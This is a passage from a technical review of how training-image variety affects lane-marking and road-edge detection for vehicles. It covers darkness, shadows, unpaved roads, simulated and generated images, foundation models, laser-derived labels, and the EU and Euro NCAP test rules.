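For lane markings, the loss can be much smaller. In the OpenLane tests by Wu and colleagues, a lane detector trained on daytime images lost only 2 points of F1 at night. A car's headlights light the paint just ahead, whereas nuScenes models also have to find unlit objects to the sides and rear. The loss for a grass verge or a kerb is probably between these two, since the headlights reach it but it lacks bright paint. The night-time failures in Suleymanov's work suggest that the loss for physical edges can be severe, but a few images aren't enough to show whether daytime-only training caused them.

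Another way to reduce the effect of darkness is to add a sensor that doesn't depend on daylight, as Pomerleau did with his laser scanner. RoboBEV tested this with BEVFusion, another object detector. In artificial darkness, its score fell from 41.2 to 10.8 with cameras alone, but only from 71.4 to 67.9 with cameras and a laser scanner. With the scanner alone, it scored 69.3, so adding the darkened camera images slightly lowered the score.

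### Worn lines and misleading lines

Unlike darkness and fog, which affect the whole image, problems with markings are usually local. Either the paint is missing or something else looks like paint. Pan and colleagues' network scored less than half as high on CULane's roads without visible lines as on its normal roads. The comparison varies only the test images, and it doesn't isolate the effect of missing paint, because unmarked roads also differ from marked ones in width, traffic and surroundings. Some of the errors may also be reasonable disagreements with the annotators, who had to guess where the lines belonged.

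In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied misleading patterns such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks, many of which run along the road as paint does. They built 94 scenes in the CARLA simulator and added 14 types of pattern at five levels of severity, changing one factor at a time. They trained lane detectors on 40,000 simulated images without the patterns, and the test set had 50,292 images.

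On average, the patterns lowered accuracy by 5.27% and F1 by 10.49%. Shadows lowered accuracy the most, by 7.20%. An earlier version of the benchmark, *LanEvil* (2024), reported almost the same average losses, 5.37% and 10.70%, but the two versions share much of their material, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

F1 may have fallen further than accuracy because of false lines. If accuracy is defined here as in TuSimple, an extra line along a shadow's edge lowers only F1. Lines displaced beyond the tolerance could also have contributed to the gap, because each counts in F1 as both a false line and a missed one.

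Shadows appear to hurt detection much more in CULane than in the simulator. Pan and colleagues' network scored nearly 24 points lower on CULane's shadow images than on its normal-road images. The difference between CULane and the simulator is partly due to different measures and detectors. But CULane's shadow images also come from different streets than its normal-road images, perhaps with more trees and parked cars, whereas the simulator can render the same scene with and without the shadow. The simulated result therefore isolates the shadow's effect better, provided the simulated shadows are realistic enough.

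Zhang and colleagues also tested driving models that answer questions about a scene in words. Misleading patterns lowered the grades of their answers by only 2.03%. This doesn't mean such models are safer, because a written answer can give the right number of lanes even if the model has misjudged where a line runs. When the team connected the open-source driving system OpenPilot to the simulator, some patterns made it decide wrongly and crash. Road trials have tested production cars on worn markings, but the training sets for those cars' systems are usually undisclosed.

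Changing the training images helped somewhat. The team's defence, which trains a detector on examples chosen or altered to be hard for it, improved lane detectors by 4.23% under misleading patterns. Because the defence targets hard examples in general, this gain doesn't isolate the effect of adding shadows or tyre marks. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on real images, training with lane counts also reduced false lines along tyre marks, but the roads and cameras in the training set also changed.

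Pomerleau's experiment with structured noise was better controlled, because he kept the same highway images and altered only patches near the sides. A modern equivalent would paint tar seams or cracks into a random half of a set of road images without changing the labels, train one detector on the original set and another on the altered set, and test both on real roads with seams. If the second detector marked fewer false lines without missing more real ones, the lack of seams in the original images would be the cause of the extra false lines. The test roads would also need to include faded lines, since a detector that learns to ignore thin dark seams might start to ignore thin worn paint.

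### Unpaved roads

A forest track has no painted lines, so its only boundary is a change of surface. Klomp and de With (2023), in *Robust Path Planning in the Wild for Automatic Look-Ahead Camera Control*, trained a network to mark the road area in images of almost any road, in order to keep a movable camera on a vehicle pointed along the road ahead. Their results are directly relevant to physical edges, because the outline of the road area is the road edge.

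They measured the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and labelled road areas. On a road 3 m wide, a prediction that falls 10 cm short on both sides has an IoU of 2.8/3, or 93%, and one that falls 28 cm short on both sides has an IoU of about 81%. These examples assume that the errors lie along the edges, but the actual errors may be elsewhere. The nearby road also fills most of the pixels in a photograph, so a prediction can score well even if it misplaces the edge in the distance.

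Klomp and de With started with a network already trained on seven large image collections, including several of city driving. They trained it further on different datasets and tested each version on 283 images from several places in the Netherlands, 116 from forests and fields in Austria, and WildDash, a difficult set of mostly urban scenes. They recorded another 114 images at one forest location in the Netherlands to use in training.

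| Images used in further training | Netherlands | Austria | WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 88.0 | 80.9 |
| BDD100K | 25.6 | 68.7 | 82.9 |
| Cityscapes (urban) | 88.6 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| YCOR (off-road) | 92.7 | 94.1 | 78.4 |
| RUGD (off-road robot) | 13.8 | 3.0 | 37.1 |
| 114 Dutch images | 91.8 | 94.5 | 59.3 |
| Seven public datasets | 81.4 | 94.3 | 81.8 |
| Seven public datasets without RUGD | 90.7 | 94.4 | 84.9 |
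| Seven public datasets and Dutch images | 92.8 | 96.4 | 84.4 |
| Seven public datasets and Dutch images, without RUGD | 92.7 | 96.1 | 84.0 |

Adding 114 Dutch images to the seven public datasets raised the Dutch score by 11.4 points, but removing RUGD without adding any images raised it by 9.3. With RUGD already removed, adding the Dutch images raised the score by only 2.0 points. In Austria, they raised it by about 2 points with or without RUGD. Two points is therefore a better estimate than 11.4 of what the new images contributed on unfamiliar roads.

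RUGD did harm because a small robot recorded its images with the camera close to the ground, mostly while driving beside the paths instead of on them. Klomp and de With drew an equal number of images from each dataset in every round of training, so RUGD supplied one seventh of the examples. When the 114 Dutch images were added, they made up one eighth of the examples, so each was used many times. An engineer has to decide whether to include an unusual dataset and how much weight to give it.

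Training on YCOR worked almost as well in the Netherlands as training on the best mixture, although YCOR has only 982 images. They cover concrete, dirt, gravel and tyre tracks at four locations. BDD100K has much more varied weather but mostly urban roads, and further training on it made the network worse on unpaved ones. However, Cityscapes has almost exclusively paved roads and still scored 88.6 in the Netherlands, so variety of surface may not be the deciding factor. Some low scores may reflect how the road was labelled more than whether it was detected. A network can outline a gravel track correctly but call it "gravel" instead of "road", and Klomp and de With list such confusions among the causes of holes in the predicted road.

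The network trained further on 114 Dutch images alone had already learned from the large collections, so its scores don't show that 114 pictures are enough to learn to recognise forest roads. The narrow further training also lowered its WildDash score from 80.9 to 59.3. Mixing in the public datasets avoided that drop, though the mixture still scored about 3 points lower on WildDash than Cityscapes alone. Madan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they spread a fixed number of training images over more combinations.

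One of the remaining failures comes from a difference in labelling rules. On a track with two wheel ruts and grass between them, the network sometimes drew two roads. Each rut has its own label in the public datasets, while Klomp and de With label the whole track as one road. In one test image, the network wrongly merged two parallel roads separated by a strip of grass. The network therefore learned a labelling rule from the Dutch training images as well as the look of a forest road, and the 2-point gain includes both.

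Few of the unpaved images show darkness or rain, so the good scores apply mainly to dry days. The network sometimes labelled pale sandy roads as snow, and Klomp and de With found that counting everything labelled "snow" as road could help. They warn that this works only where real snow never falls. In a snowy country, the same rule would count a snow-covered verge as road, and the detector would miss the road's edge.

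## Simulated images, generated images and broad pretraining

Klomp and de With improved their forest-road network with images recorded on drives through Dutch woods, in which the road had been outlined by hand. Doing this for every kind of road, light and camera would be slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper sources of variety. They have rendered roads in simulators, altered photographs with image generators, started from networks already trained on broad image collections, and derived labels from laser scans. So far, the evidence is strongest for generating new weather and light, though scores on generated test images exaggerate the benefit.

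### Simulated roads

A simulator stores the position of every line on its roads, so its images come with exact labels. *CARLANE* (Gebele, Stuhr and Haselberger, 2022) tested how well such images prepare a detector to find lane markings in real images. The researchers collected images in five towns of the CARLA simulator and varied the weather, time of day, camera position, and roadside buildings and plants. The simulated vehicle wandered up to 1.2 m to either side of the lane's centre, and up to five other vehicles hid parts of the markings. The researchers also matched the mix of bends and straights to that of the real roads.

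They built three datasets, each with labelled simulated images and unlabelled real ones for training:

| Dataset | Simulated images | Real images | What the real images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoLane | 80,000 | 43,843 | Tracks for a one-eighth-scale model car, with two markings |
| TuLane | 24,000 | 3,268 | American highways, from TuSimple |
| MuLane | 48,000 | 6,536 | Both, in equal numbers |

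Gebele and colleagues compared four adaptation methods. Three train a second network to tell simulated images from real ones by their features, and train the detector's feature layers to make this harder, so that both kinds of image end up with similar features. The fourth, the team's own, groups images with similar features across the two sets and uses the detector's confident predictions on real images as provisional labels. The table gives the percentage of labelled points that the detector found and the percentage of lines that it missed.

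| Training | MoLane, points found | MoLane, lines missed | TuLane, points found | TuLane, lines missed | MuLane, points found | MuLane, lines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated images only | 89.4 | 25.3 | 87.4 | 23.5 | 88.0 | 26.1 |
| Adapted with the team's method | 93.9 | 7.2 | 91.6 | 16.2 | 91.6 | 17.4 |
| Labelled real images | 97.4 | 0.5 | 95.0 | 3.8 | 96.6 | 2.5 |

Adaptation closed about half of the gap in points found. Missed lines matter more for a vehicle, and the adapted detectors still missed 4 to 14 times as many as the detectors trained on real labels. One adaptation method, DANN, made the detector worse on MoLane and MuLane.

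For MoLane, the detector trained on only 2,000 labelled real images outperformed the one trained on 80,000 simulated images and 43,843 unlabelled real ones. If an engineer can photograph the destination, labelling a few thousand of the photographs may be a better use of time than adapting a detector from simulation. Adaptation avoids the labelling, but someone still has to drive at the destination to collect images.

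A detector trained only on simulated images transferred about as well as detectors trained on some real datasets. Its false-line and missed-line rates imply an F1 of about 71 on TuSimple, close to the 70.3 that CLRNet achieved after training on CULane's photographs. However, the two detectors differ, and Gebele and colleagues had corrected the test labels and matched the simulated lanes to TuSimple's, which probably helped.

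*CARLANE* doesn't show whether the varied weather helped. TuSimple was recorded mostly in good or medium conditions, the model-car tracks had no weather, and the team didn't train a detector without the variation for comparison. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) gives more direct evidence from a related task, detecting aircraft runways. A detector trained only on real daytime images lost 43% of its performance at night. Detectors also trained on simulated night images lost some accuracy, but still performed reasonably well.

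### New surroundings for known lanes

Researchers can keep the lane shapes from a real map and generate the scenery around them, instead of building a whole simulated town. Lee, Heo and Kim (2023), in *HD Maps are Lane Detection Generalizers*, started with detailed maps of South Korean cities and 7,184 photographs taken at known positions. They projected the mapped lane markings into each photograph to get a lane mask, an image that shows only the lines. They then trained a generator to turn these masks into road scenes and used it to produce 100 scenes for each mask. The lines in each scene stayed in the same positions as in the mask, so the scenes needed no new labels.

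Many of those scenes looked alike, so the team selected a varied subset. Let $w(k,l)$ be the similarity of images *k* and *l*, and let *Q* be the set selected so far. The procedure starts with the least similar pair and then repeatedly adds the image

$$k^*=\arg\min_{k\notin Q}\ \sum_{l\in Q} w(k,l)$$

For scenery, *w* is a standard score of how closely two images match in structure at several scales. For lane masks, the software describes each line by its sideways position at fixed heights in the image and compresses this list to a few numbers. It then adds up the distances between the nearest lines of the two masks, plus a penalty for each line that one mask has and the other lacks. (The algorithm as printed sums over the unselected images, and it treats the lane distance as a similarity, which would favour near-duplicates. The formula above follows the stated aim.)

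A low sum doesn't guarantee variety. Suppose *Q* has two images. A candidate with similarities of 0.95 and 0.05 to them has a sum of 1.0, and one with 0.55 and 0.55 has a sum of 1.1. The procedure picks the first, although it nearly duplicates an image in *Q*. Picking the candidate whose highest single similarity is lowest would avoid this.

Neither the generator nor the detector, GANet, was trained on CULane. GANet's F1 score there was 34.9 after training on the Korean photographs and 39.6 after training on the selected scenes. The scenes helped most where arrows marked the road (8.7 points) and on crowded roads (8.1), and less at night (3.0), in shadow (1.7) and in dazzling light (1.2). This pattern is plausible for a generator that learned what surroundings look like from one set of recordings, since it can rearrange their contents more easily than it can produce new lighting. A version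 of GANet trained on CULane itself scored 78.5 in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so the generated scenes closed only about a tenth of the gap.

Choosing which generated images to use mattered at least as much as generating them. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with TuSimple as the source, the F1 on CULane was 24.1 with the original images, 27.3 with generated scenes added and 31.2 with only a selected subset of those scenes added. With the Korean maps, five selected scenes per mask worked better than ten, whether the ten were random or selected, so adding more generated images of the same lanes did not in itself improve results.

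A detector trained on the same set reached 92.4% accuracy on TuSimple, close to the 95.9% of one trained on TuSimple itself. Lee and colleagues don't give a TuSimple score for training on the Korean photographs alone, so it is unknown how much the generated scenes contributed. They also present their result as better than adaptation from simulation, for which they list 82.9% at best, but most adaptation methods in *CARLANE* reached between 91% and 93%.

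### Generated weather and light

Newer generators can change the weather or the time of day in an existing photograph. *HG-Lane* does this to 5,000 normal scenes from CULane. Software extracts the edges in each photograph and adds the labelled lane markings where the image has the colour of paint. A pretrained image generator then fills in this sketch, following a text prompt that specifies snow, rain, fog, night or dusk. For night and dusk, an image-editing model then adjusts the colours. Each real photograph yields five generated images, which share its labels.

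*HG-Lane* trained the detector CLRNet on three sets: 3,500 normal images, 21,000 normal images, and 21,000 images split evenly across six conditions. Increasing the number of normal images from 3,500 to 21,000 raised the overall F1 on the six conditions only from 68.7 to 68.9. The score improved on normal roads but fell from 70.1 to 62.7 at night. Training on the mixed set gave an overall F1 of 88.5.

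This is one of the few comparisons that change variety while keeping the number of images the same. However, the same software made the training and test images for every condition except normal. The team therefore collected and labelled 200 real images for each of the five conditions as a second test. The table compares the two tests.

| Condition | Generated test, normal training images | Generated test, six conditions in training | Real test, CULane training images | Real test, six conditions in training |
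|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 51.8 | 84.9 | 35.4 | 55.7 |
| Rain | 71.5 | 85.3 | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| Fog | 58.3 | 85.4 | 50.0 | 65.6 |
| Night | 62.7 | 91.6 | 22.5 | 60.0 |
| Dusk | 75.6 | 92.0 | 20.8 | 69.3 |

Generated images clearly helped on real roads too, except in rain, where the gain was under 3 points. The large gains at night and dusk are harder to interpret. CULane contains night images, and Pan and colleagues' older network scored 66.1 on them, so a score of 22.5 on the new photographs suggests that they also differed from CULane in camera or place. Scores were also low when lines had to be located precisely. When a match required an IoU above 0.75, which allows two parallel lines to be only about 4 pixels apart, F1 on the real images rose from 21.6 to 27.5, compared with 72.8 on the generated ones.

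Cleaning up images before detection was less effective than training on generated images. Software that removes snow from photographs raised CLRNet's score on real snow to 37.2 at best, compared with 55.7 after training on generated snow. Fog removal raised the score on fog to 53.2, compared with 65.6 after training on generated fog. Cleaning also takes several milliseconds per image while the vehicle is driving, and training on generated images adds no delay.

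The largest test comes from NVIDIA, which makes the generator it evaluates. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a labelled map to draw lane lines, road boundaries and vehicles as the camera would see them, then have a video generator turn the drawing into a realistic clip. A language model rewrites the clip's description to call for one of seven settings, such as fog, snow or night. The team trained several versions of a detector that locates lane lines and road boundaries in three dimensions. They added generated clips to the training data for some versions and, for others, the same number of clips with pixels altered to give a simple imitation of rain, fog or darkness. The table shows F1 as a percentage on 2,800 other real clips.

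| Training set | All | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real clips | 53.2 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| With simple alterations, one for every two real clips | 54.8 | 48.3 | 54.8 | 56.3 |
| With generated clips, one for every two real clips | 56.4 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 57.5 |
| With generated clips, one for every real clip | 56.6 | 50.6 | 57.2 | 58.1 |

Generated clips raised scores in rain and fog by nearly 5 points, a larger gain than at night. The simple alterations achieved about half of the improvement with a tiny fraction of the computation. Doubling the proportion of generated clips barely changed the scores. In a related test that used six cameras to find vehicles, the higher proportion removed the benefit.

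The benefit also shrank as the number of real clips grew. Ren and colleagues report a relative gain in fog of 9.4% with 2,000 real clips and 2.4% with 20,000. They attribute the smaller gain to saturation and expect more varied prompts to help. The larger real set may instead have already included more fog. The scores also combine road boundaries with lane lines, so they don't show how much detection of the physical edge improved.

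All of this variety required data collection. NVIDIA trained the generator on about 20,000 hours of its own driving data, selected for a mix of weather, light and traffic, whereas 2,000 clips amount to a few hours. The generator made some of the variety in that data available to a detector with a small training set. The range of scenes it can generate still depends on its training data, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that such generators often perform poorly on scenes that are rare in their training data.

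### What the generator leaves out or adds

A generator changes only what the prompt and the control image allow it to change. *HG-Lane* generates images of each road in five new conditions but keeps the road, camera position and lane lines the same, and it predicts some location bias as a result. Klinghoffer and colleagues re-rendered scenes from new camera positions, and a training set could include both kinds of image. Neither method would replace a verge with a ditch unless someone thought to specify that change.

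Preserving labels can also make a condition unrealistically easy. Real snow often covers the paint, but *HG-Lane* feeds the paint's position to the generator so that the label stays correct. A detector may then train on many snowy roads with visible lines and few without. Physical edges pose a further difficulty because only lane markings get special treatment in the sketch. If the generator moved a kerb or buried it in a snowbank, the software wouldn't detect the change, and a road-edge label copied from the original image would be wrong.

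Artefacts are the other danger. Pomerleau's network had learned to steer by the smears that his image-filling software left, and a modern detector could likewise learn to find lines by a faint halo that a generator draws around them. The ratio of generated to real images affects how strong this temptation is. Suppose the halo gives the right position in 99% of generated images and 50% of real ones, while genuine cues are right in 90% of both. With five generated images for each real one, the halo is right in

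$$\frac{5\times 99+50}{6}=90.8\%$$

of the training images. A detector that had to choose one cue would choose the halo and then be right only half the time on real roads. With equal numbers of generated and real images, the halo is right in 74.5%, and the detector would choose the genuine cues. A network flexible enough to use the halo only where there is one would avoid the damage, but it would also learn little from the generated images.

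Ren and colleagues use a model to check each clip for vanishing objects, distorted shapes and flickering textures, and this check rejected 3% of the clips. It removes visible artefacts, but a detector can exploit patterns too faint or too regular for a viewer to notice. One could test for such patterns by generating new daylight versions of daytime scenes, training one detector on these and another on the originals, and comparing the two on real daytime roads. The generated versions add no new conditions, so any drop in performance would come from the generator.

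How realistic a generated image looks is only a rough guide to its value for training. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026), when training included no real night images, only one of the image generators improved both types of detector over daytime-only training. The paper concludes that the generator must also preserve the details the detector needs. Adding real night images equal to 5% of the generated set brought one detector's miss rate to 17.0%, compared with 16.0% after training on all the real night images. That result is for pedestrians, but if it held for road edges, a few real photographs of a missing condition would be well worth collecting.

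Training on real images of a condition can also improve a model more than training on generated ones. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) added either real or generated rain images to a training set of clear-weather driving scenes. The model scored 35.9 in real rain when trained with the real images and 31.9 with the generated ones. At night the two versions scored almost the same, 21.5 and 21.8.

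### Starting from a broadly trained network

A network can also learn from varied images before it is trained on labelled roads. Vision foundation models learn from very large image collections, usually without labels. Meta's widely used DINOv2 was trained largely to produce matching descriptions of different crops and altered versions of the same photograph, so its features have to stay similar across many changes of light and framing. An engineer then adds a head that outputs lines or a map, and trains it on road images.

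The engineer can leave the original network frozen, retrain all of it, or make a small correction to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to make the correction. It keeps each large weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* is 768 by 768, it holds 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 32, *B* is 768 by 32 and *A* is 32 by 768, so training adjusts only 49,152 numbers. With fewer numbers to adjust, the network has less scope to memorise a small training set or overwrite what it already learned.

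Barın, Aydemir and Güney (2024), in *Robust Bird's Eye View Segmentation by Adapting DINOv2*, compared a conventional network with DINOv2 for marking vehicles in a bird's-eye view of nuScenes scenes. The conventional network had an IoU of 42.3. DINOv2 scored 34.3 when frozen, 41.5 when fully retrained and 42.3 with LoRA, and a larger version with LoRA scored 43.4. Broad pretraining therefore added at most about one point on ordinary images.

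DINOv2 made a much larger difference on damaged images. On the RoboBEV set of artificially altered scenes, the conventional network kept less than 30% of its ordinary score in darkness, or under 13 points. The larger DINOv2 kept at least 60% in every kind of damage except failed cameras and lost frames, which means at least 26 points in darkness. None of the labelled training images had this damage, so the robustness presumably came from DINOv2's earlier training or from its design, which also differed from the conventional network's. The study didn't separate the two.

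Barın and colleagues trained every version on all 28,130 labelled nuScenes samples, so they didn't test whether pretraining reduces the number of labels needed. They also didn't test new places, and their task was to detect vehicles, which are easier to recognise than a change from asphalt to gravel.

For lane markings, the best evidence is the Canadian truck-route study by Jiang and colleagues. Their own detector, which lost less accuracy than CLRerNet when moved between the Canadian roads and TuSimple, uses a frozen DINOv2. Software compresses its description of each small patch of the image to 128 numbers. A light head estimates whether a marking crosses the patch and which other patches belong to the same marking, and a fixed procedure joins the patches into a curve. To name the type of marking, the software compares the curve's patches with stored examples of each type:

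$$\hat t=\arg\max_t\ \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_j\,\langle f_m,p_j^t\rangle$$

Here $f_m$ describes the curve's *m*-th patch, and $p_j^t$ is the *j*-th stored example of type *t*. The software finds the best match for each patch, averages the match scores over the curve and picks the type with the highest average. An engineer can add a new type, such as the marking for a car-pool lane, by storing a few examples, without retraining the detector. The head still has to find the marking before the software can name its type.

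There is less evidence for physical edges. *MapFM* (2025) puts a pretrained foundation model into an online mapping system and reports better maps. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) describes OccFeat, which pretrains a bird's-eye-view network to reproduce DINOv2's features so that it needs fewer map labels later. *MapGCLR* (2026) finds unlabelled drives through the same place and trains the network to represent that place consistently. This could teach the network to ignore weather and traffic, but it requires repeated drives along the same streets. *DINOv3* (2025), on Meta's newer model, builds larger systems for object detection, segmentation, depth and three-dimensional understanding, but not for road edges.

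To properly test how much pretraining reduces the number of labelled images needed for road-edge detection, researchers would need to train a DINOv3-based detector and a conventional one on the same sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled images, then test both on streets far from any in those sets. Even if the result were good, an engineer would still be unsure which conditions the pretraining images covered, because nobody has counted the gravel verges or unlit lanes in such a large collection.

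### Labels from laser-scanned maps

If labelling is the bottleneck, software might do the labelling. *Annotation-Free Detection of Drivable Areas and Curbs Leveraging LiDAR Point Cloud Maps* (Ma, Peng and Ma, 2026) describes a system that labels kerbs and drivable ground without human annotators. The system analyses each laser scan up to 30 m ahead, where the points are dense, and adds the kerbs and drivable ground it finds to a map. Combining many scans fills in places that a parked car hid in one of them. The system then works out where the vehicle was at each moment, retrieves the surrounding part of the map, and projects the drivable ground into the camera image. A large vision-language model checks each frame and discards those with poor labels.

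On KITTI's road images, the automatic labels had an F1 of 94.4 against the official ones, compared with 91.2 for the team's earlier single-scan method. Three networks trained on the automatic labels scored 1.4 to 2.5 points lower than the same networks trained on the official labels. For kerbs, Ma and colleagues used networks that take laser points rather than images, so the results are little evidence of how well camera-based detectors would do. Two of these networks lost less than 0.2 points of F1 with the automatic labels. The paper lists a loss of 0.4 points for the third, but that network's precision and recall imply a loss of about 1.4.

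These tests show that the automatic labels are nearly as good as manual ones on the same roads, but not whether cheaper labels improve detection on new roads, because the team didn't use the savings to add more labels. One could test this by training one detector on manual labels from one city and another on automatic labels from ten, at the same total cost, then testing both in an eleventh city. Automatic labeling would also save only part of the cost, since a vehicle with a laser scanner still has to drive every road.

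Ren and colleagues avoid the scanner by using a network that estimates lane lines, road geometry and depth from ordinary dashcam video, which could come from a far wider range of cameras and countries. They used the network to improve predictions of a vehicle's path, not to train a road-edge detector. It learned from NVIDIA's labelled recordings, so the labels it produces may be least reliable on the kinds of road missing from those recordings.

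Laser labelling has a blind spot of a different kind. Among the features that Ma and colleagues' software uses to recognise a kerb is a difference in height between neighbouring points that falls within set limits:

$$H_1\le Z_{\max}-Z_{\min}\le H_2$$

An edge where asphalt meets level gravel or short grass has no such step, so a height rule can't find it. The human annotators of the Oxford dataset could trace edges even where the road and pavement were level. The final inspection may narrow the variety further, because Ma and colleagues expect kerb detection to fail where obstacles hide the kerb or its shape is indistinct, and the inspection discards frames where detection has failed. Discarding them improves the average quality of the labels but removes difficult edges from the training set. A training set labelled this way could be very large and still have few examples of grass, the most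 common edge in the American road survey.

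## What deployed vehicles show: road tests, recalls and crash investigations

Production cars encounter far more kinds of road than any public dataset contains, but their failures are hard to trace to gaps in the training images because manufacturers seldom publish what their training sets contain. When a car drifts over a gravel verge, an outside tester can measure the drift but can't tell whether the detector had trained on gravel. The fault may also lie in the camera, the map, or steering software that failed to avoid a correctly located edge. To show that missing images caused the failure, the manufacturer would have to add images of gravel verges to the training set, retrain the detector and run it again on the original recording.

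### The EU rule and Euro NCAP's road-edge test

EU law requires passenger cars and vans to have an emergency lane-keeping system, which warns the driver when the vehicle leaves its lane unintentionally and can steer it back. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) sets the technical requirements, which have applied since July 2022 and cover only painted lines. The European Commission didn't require the systems to work on unmarked roads because it reasoned that existing ones detected lane markings and might fail without them. The system only has to warn the driver at dashed lines, which drivers may legally cross.

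Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars in Europe. Its *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes a test at a physical road edge, where the paved surface meets grass or gravel. The car drifts towards the edge on the passenger's side and has to correct its own course.

| | EU rule, steering correction | Euro NCAP, road edge |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Solid lane marking in good condition | Grass or gravel |
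| Speed | 70 to 130 km/h | 50 to 100 km/h |
| Sideways drift | 0.2 to 0.5 m/s, or 0.2 to 0.3 m/s above 100 km/h | 0.2 to 0.7 m/s |
| Farthest a tyre may go past the boundary | 0.3 m | 0.1 m |
| Light during track tests | At least 2,000 lux, no blinding sun | Over 2,000 lux, no strong shadows or direct sun ahead or behind |

The limit of 0.1 m allows only a small error in locating the edge. If the detector places the edge 20 cm too far out, a car that steers its tyre exactly to the detected edge ends up with the tyre 20 cm onto the grass and fails. The same error at a painted line would be within the EU limit. An uncorrected camera tilt of one degree can displace an edge by 35 cm at a distance of 10 m, which exceeds both limits.

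Both sets of track tests leave out most of the conditions that make edges hard to find. The EU rule requires the system to work in all light that doesn't blind the sensors, with dipped headlights if necessary, but the steering test takes place in daylight at about 72 km/h, on a flat, dry surface without large cracks. The manufacturer can supply documents instead of test results for the rest of the speed range.

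Euro NCAP's grid has 36 combinations of forward speed and drift. The manufacturer predicts which ones the car will pass, and the laboratory checks five of these at random, three from the standard range and two from a more demanding one. The laboratory normally leaves tests above 80 km/h to the manufacturer because the risk of damage is too high, and the manufacturer must back its predictions with simulations or its own track data.

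Euro NCAP awards up to 5 points for road edges, but only half a point depends on how well the system handles boundaries of different appearance, bad weather, darkness and sun glare. Each of these four is worth 0.125 points, or 2.5% of the road-edge score. The evidence for weather and glare comes from the manufacturer's own driving data, while Euro NCAP can ask for a night test with high beams. A car that could detect only a dry grass or gravel edge in daylight could still score 4.5 of the 5 points.

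Manufacturers can also design their systems to pass a fixed test. According to the Australian car website carsales, Euro NCAP accused some of them of tuning their lane-keeping systems to its protocols instead of making them work safely in the real world. The accusation is about how the systems intervene, so it isn't evidence about their training images. But a manufacturer could also collect training images that match the test tracks, and a high score would then be weak evidence that its system detects other verges.

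UN Regulation 178, which extended the EU rule to other countries, came into force in January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. That month, Australia proposed adding road edges to the regulation. In the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R178* (2026), Germany's representative replied that Euro NCAP's requirements could be tested in five to seven laboratories whose road edges are well known, whereas a regulation must account for the full variety of real edges. The manufacturers' association said that Euro NCAP's protocol was not fully developed and that it was too early to adopt it. Japan's representative was willing to wait for further research. GlobalAutoRegs lists later drafts up to May 2026, and their summaries mention lane markings but no requirement for road edges.

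### Lane markings on public roads

Most field studies of production cars concern painted lane markings. In South Australia, Elsegood and Mackenzie (2021) fitted two cars with video cameras and a GPS receiver and drove them along a route of about 80 km. They used software to determine where each car's lane-support system had detected the markings. The overall detection rate was 97.8%. The two cars detected similar total lengths of marking but differed in how often they lost detection.

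A rate of 97.8% over 80 km leaves about 1.8 km undetected, or about a minute of driving at 100 km/h. A single one-minute interruption could let the car leave the road, though sixty one-second interruptions might cause little trouble. Because the rate measures recall, it doesn't count false lines and can't be compared directly with F1 scores on CULane.

Elsegood and Mackenzie (2023) give the same average rate for Victor Harbor Road in *A review of SA line markings for suitability with lane support systems* and map where the cars missed markings. They suggest shadows as a possible cause, which is consistent with the lower scores that researchers found in shadow. But without knowing the training images or repeating the drive in different light, it is impossible to tell whether more shadowed images would have helped.

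In *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) varied the road markings in a study in Texas and Minnesota. They tested an aftermarket camera system and cars from Ford, Tesla and Toyota on a closed course and on public roads. *Pavement Markings to Support Automated Vehicles* (2025), a summary from Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT), reports that the cameras adequately detected most markings. At night, detection was better with longer stripes and shorter gaps.

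One possible reason is that longer stripes give the camera more paint to detect, even when the pattern still repeats every 12 m. If headlights illuminate 36 m of a dashed line, 3 m stripes with 9 m gaps provide 9 m of lit paint, while 4.5 m stripes with 7.5 m gaps provide 13.5 m, or 50% more.

iMOVE Australia (2020), a transport research centre, reports that the cameras on an Australian research car detected painted lines better at night than by day. At night, headlights make reflective paint stand out and the sun casts no shadows. The same cameras had trouble with cracks, water on the road, stop lines at junctions and "ghost lines", the traces of old markings. By contrast, CLRNet found almost no lines in CULane's night images after training on TuSimple. The Australian result shows that poor performance at night isn't inevitable, but the cameras, roads and detectors all differed between the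 two tests, so it doesn't show that night images are unnecessary for training.

Emergency bays beside a motorway could cause a different kind of error. At a bay, the edge of the paved surface moves outwards while the lane continues straight, so a lane-keeping system has to distinguish the road edge from the lane edge. If a detector confused the two, adding more images of bays to its training data might help.

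Road authorities can also help by making roads easier for detectors to read. *Road marking practice to support new and future vehicles* (2020), published by Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, found that contrast between the marking and the surrounding surface was critical. Line width, lane width and the continuity of the line also affected detection. The report estimated that the safety benefits of better markings would be 3.28 times their cost. Repainting a faded line would also make the road look more like the clearly marked roads common in lane datasets, with no need to retrain the detector.

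Repainting doesn't help where there is no line. An audit described in ARRB's *Roads that cars can read* found that most freeways and highways in Australia and New Zealand could support lane keeping, but significant parts of the network lacked edge lines. On those roads, a system needs to detect the physical edge. Austroads' *Implications of Pavement Markings for Machine Vision* (2020) notes that automated steering also uses kerbs and shoulders, but its trials focused on markings, so they don't show how reliably production cars detect kerbs and shoulders.

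### Rain on the windscreen and water on the paint

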